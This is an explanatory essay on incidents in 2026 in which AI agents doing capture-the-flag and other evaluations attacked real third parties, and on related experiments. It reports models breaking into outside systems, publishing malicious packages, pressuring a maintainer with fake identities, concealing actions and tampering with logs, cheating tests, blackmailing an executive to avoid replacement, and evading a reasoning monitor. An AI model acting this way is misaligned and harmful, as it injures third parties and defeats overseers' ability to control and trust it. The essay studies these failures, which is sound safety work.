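Security exercises give an AI system about as clear a goal as anyone can write. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the system has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. It either retrieves the right data or it doesn't. In 2026, several companies found that models working on such exercises had broken into the computers of unrelated real organisations.

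### Four searches for a flag

Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. It had not told them which systems they were allowed to attack.

| Model | Obstacle | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
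| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target, and copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed a way into the fictional company | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
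| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

All four models did harm while pursuing the task they were given. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had another goal, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although most of the models in them probably never had a similar opportunity.

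*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July before the fourth case came to light, called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models had reason to think everything they reached was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models themselves for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and for recklessness, meaning that they kept working on the task even when this could do harm.

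### Mistaken or indifferent?

Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records and changed some of the evidence in front of them. This tested whether the models attacked a real company because they thought it was fictional, or would have attacked even if they thought it was real. Attacking because of a mistaken belief is a factual error, but a model that would attack regardless is more like the factory agent, which can predict the poisoned stream perfectly and gives it no weight.

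Mythos 5 looks partly indifferent to whether its target was real. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for only 1 per cent of its actions. In another test, Anthropic added signs that the target was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went outside the exercise in roughly 45 per cent, about as often as before.

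In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent and kept its plan. If the attack is sure to get the flag, going ahead at 5 per cent makes sense only if harming a real company is less than 20 times as bad as getting the flag is good. At 1 per cent, the limit rises to 100 times, so the same plan looks much easier to defend.

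Warnings did, however, change what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic inserted an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, the model never made the original upload, although in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three steps earlier. An agent with a fixed goal should give an instruction the same weight three steps later, so this looks more like a habit of continuing whatever it was already doing.

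Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but wrongly assumed it had permission to attack. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which the model touched the company's system from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented this incident, though the model could also have checked whether anyone had given it permission.

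The internal research model stopped by itself, but in reruns from the same point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four steps of losing its target. The pi calculator would never use that option, because giving up produces no digits. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command to end the task didn't work.

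The lack of concealment is only partly reassuring. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The system flagged only about 1 per cent of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's reasoning was full of claims that nothing was real. Given only the actions, it flagged about half. A model's mistaken reasoning can therefore mislead the people watching it, even when the model isn't trying to deceive them.

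### When the internet was open on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

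When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 concealed what it had done by editing its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the intended exercise, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to succeed.

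Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident in simulations. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every observed run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

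They then placed eight models in 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
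| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A model can score low without being safe. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mainly said that the attack would be impractical, so a more capable model with the same attitude might attack. The newer Claude models more often objected that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. But they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

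### OpenAI, Meta and Google

In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated. METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had shared ideas on an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

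These agents seem to have aimed for the score more than the skill it was supposed to measure, as a model trained with a fallible grader might. Building their message board also resembles pursuing one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, since the board gave each agent access to the work of hundreds of others. When the company deleted the board, the agents built another, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

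Meta's case was closer to Anthropic's. A testing error gave one of its models internet access, and the model broke into another company's systems. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. METR (2026), however, reported in August that it had found no attacks on third parties in a first scan of its own evaluations.

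### Impossible tasks and tempting means

Many of these models did harm after the intended route had failed. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, tests this situation experimentally. The researchers changed programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could then pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one version. On a simpler set of tasks, telling it to stop and report any contradiction reduced its cheating to about 1 per cent. The model could therefore recognise the problem, but it needed to be told that stopping was acceptable.

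Anthropic built similar tests after its own incidents. One was a simulated exercise that could be solved only by breaking the rules. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Another test used ordinary software and data tasks that the model could finish only by breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none.

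In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident, none of the eight regular Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic had also tried giving Mythos 5 impossible tasks in training and rewarding it for accepting failure, but released a version without this training, partly because employees found that version more usable. Anthropic now calls that decision a mistake, though it hasn't found a single cause of the model's behaviour.

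*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) looked for instrumental goals by comparing models trained by reinforcement learning to reach objectives with models trained mainly on human feedback. It reported a case in which a model told to make money set about copying itself. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of step, but a model that proposes copying itself in a short written task may be a long way from doing it.

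In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managed email at a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Models almost never used blackmail when they faced no threat and no conflict with their assigned goal. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect their goals. In other experiments, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, at rates that depend heavily on the instructions.

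### What would explain the behaviour?

Some of this looks like instrumental convergence at an early stage. While searching for a flag, Mythos 5 tried to get money without being told to, because it thought it needed a phone number. The theory predicts that a system will seek resources for the sake of its task in this way. But Mythos 5 sought very little, and the internal research model gave up its task as soon as it had permission. Neither did anything like building up power for later use.

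The models may instead have been imitating text. People have written a great deal about hacking contests and about machines that blackmail their makers, and a model given the beginning of such a story may continue it. This plausibly explains the blackmail experiment, but it explains less well why Mythos 5 broke rules in ordinary software work, or why training Opus 4.8 to exploit rewards raised its rate of attacks from zero to 38 per cent.

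Ambiguous instructions explain much of what Opus 4.7 did, but much less of what Mythos 5 did. The effect of the artificial settings is harder to account for, because a model that suspects a situation is fake may behave better if it thinks it is being judged, or worse if it thinks its victims don't exist. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm only after saying that their surroundings were fake.

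A test that separated these explanations would change one thing at a time:

| Change to the test | What it would suggest if the harm stopped |
|---|---|
| Make the harmful action useless for the task | The model was choosing means to an end |
| Rewrite the scenario so that it no longer resembles a familiar story | The model was imitating text |
| List exactly which systems are off limits | The instructions were ambiguous |
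| Convince the model that the people and systems are real | The model thought nobody could get hurt |

The last change is the hardest, because researchers can't safely use real victims and models are getting better at spotting simulations. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with many unrelated goals, since Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and nearly all the 2026 evidence comes from agents looking for a flag or a high score. They should also let some agents succeed and see what they do with any money, accounts or access they have gained. In Bostrom's example, an agent told to make a million paperclips would keep all these resources in case it had miscounted.
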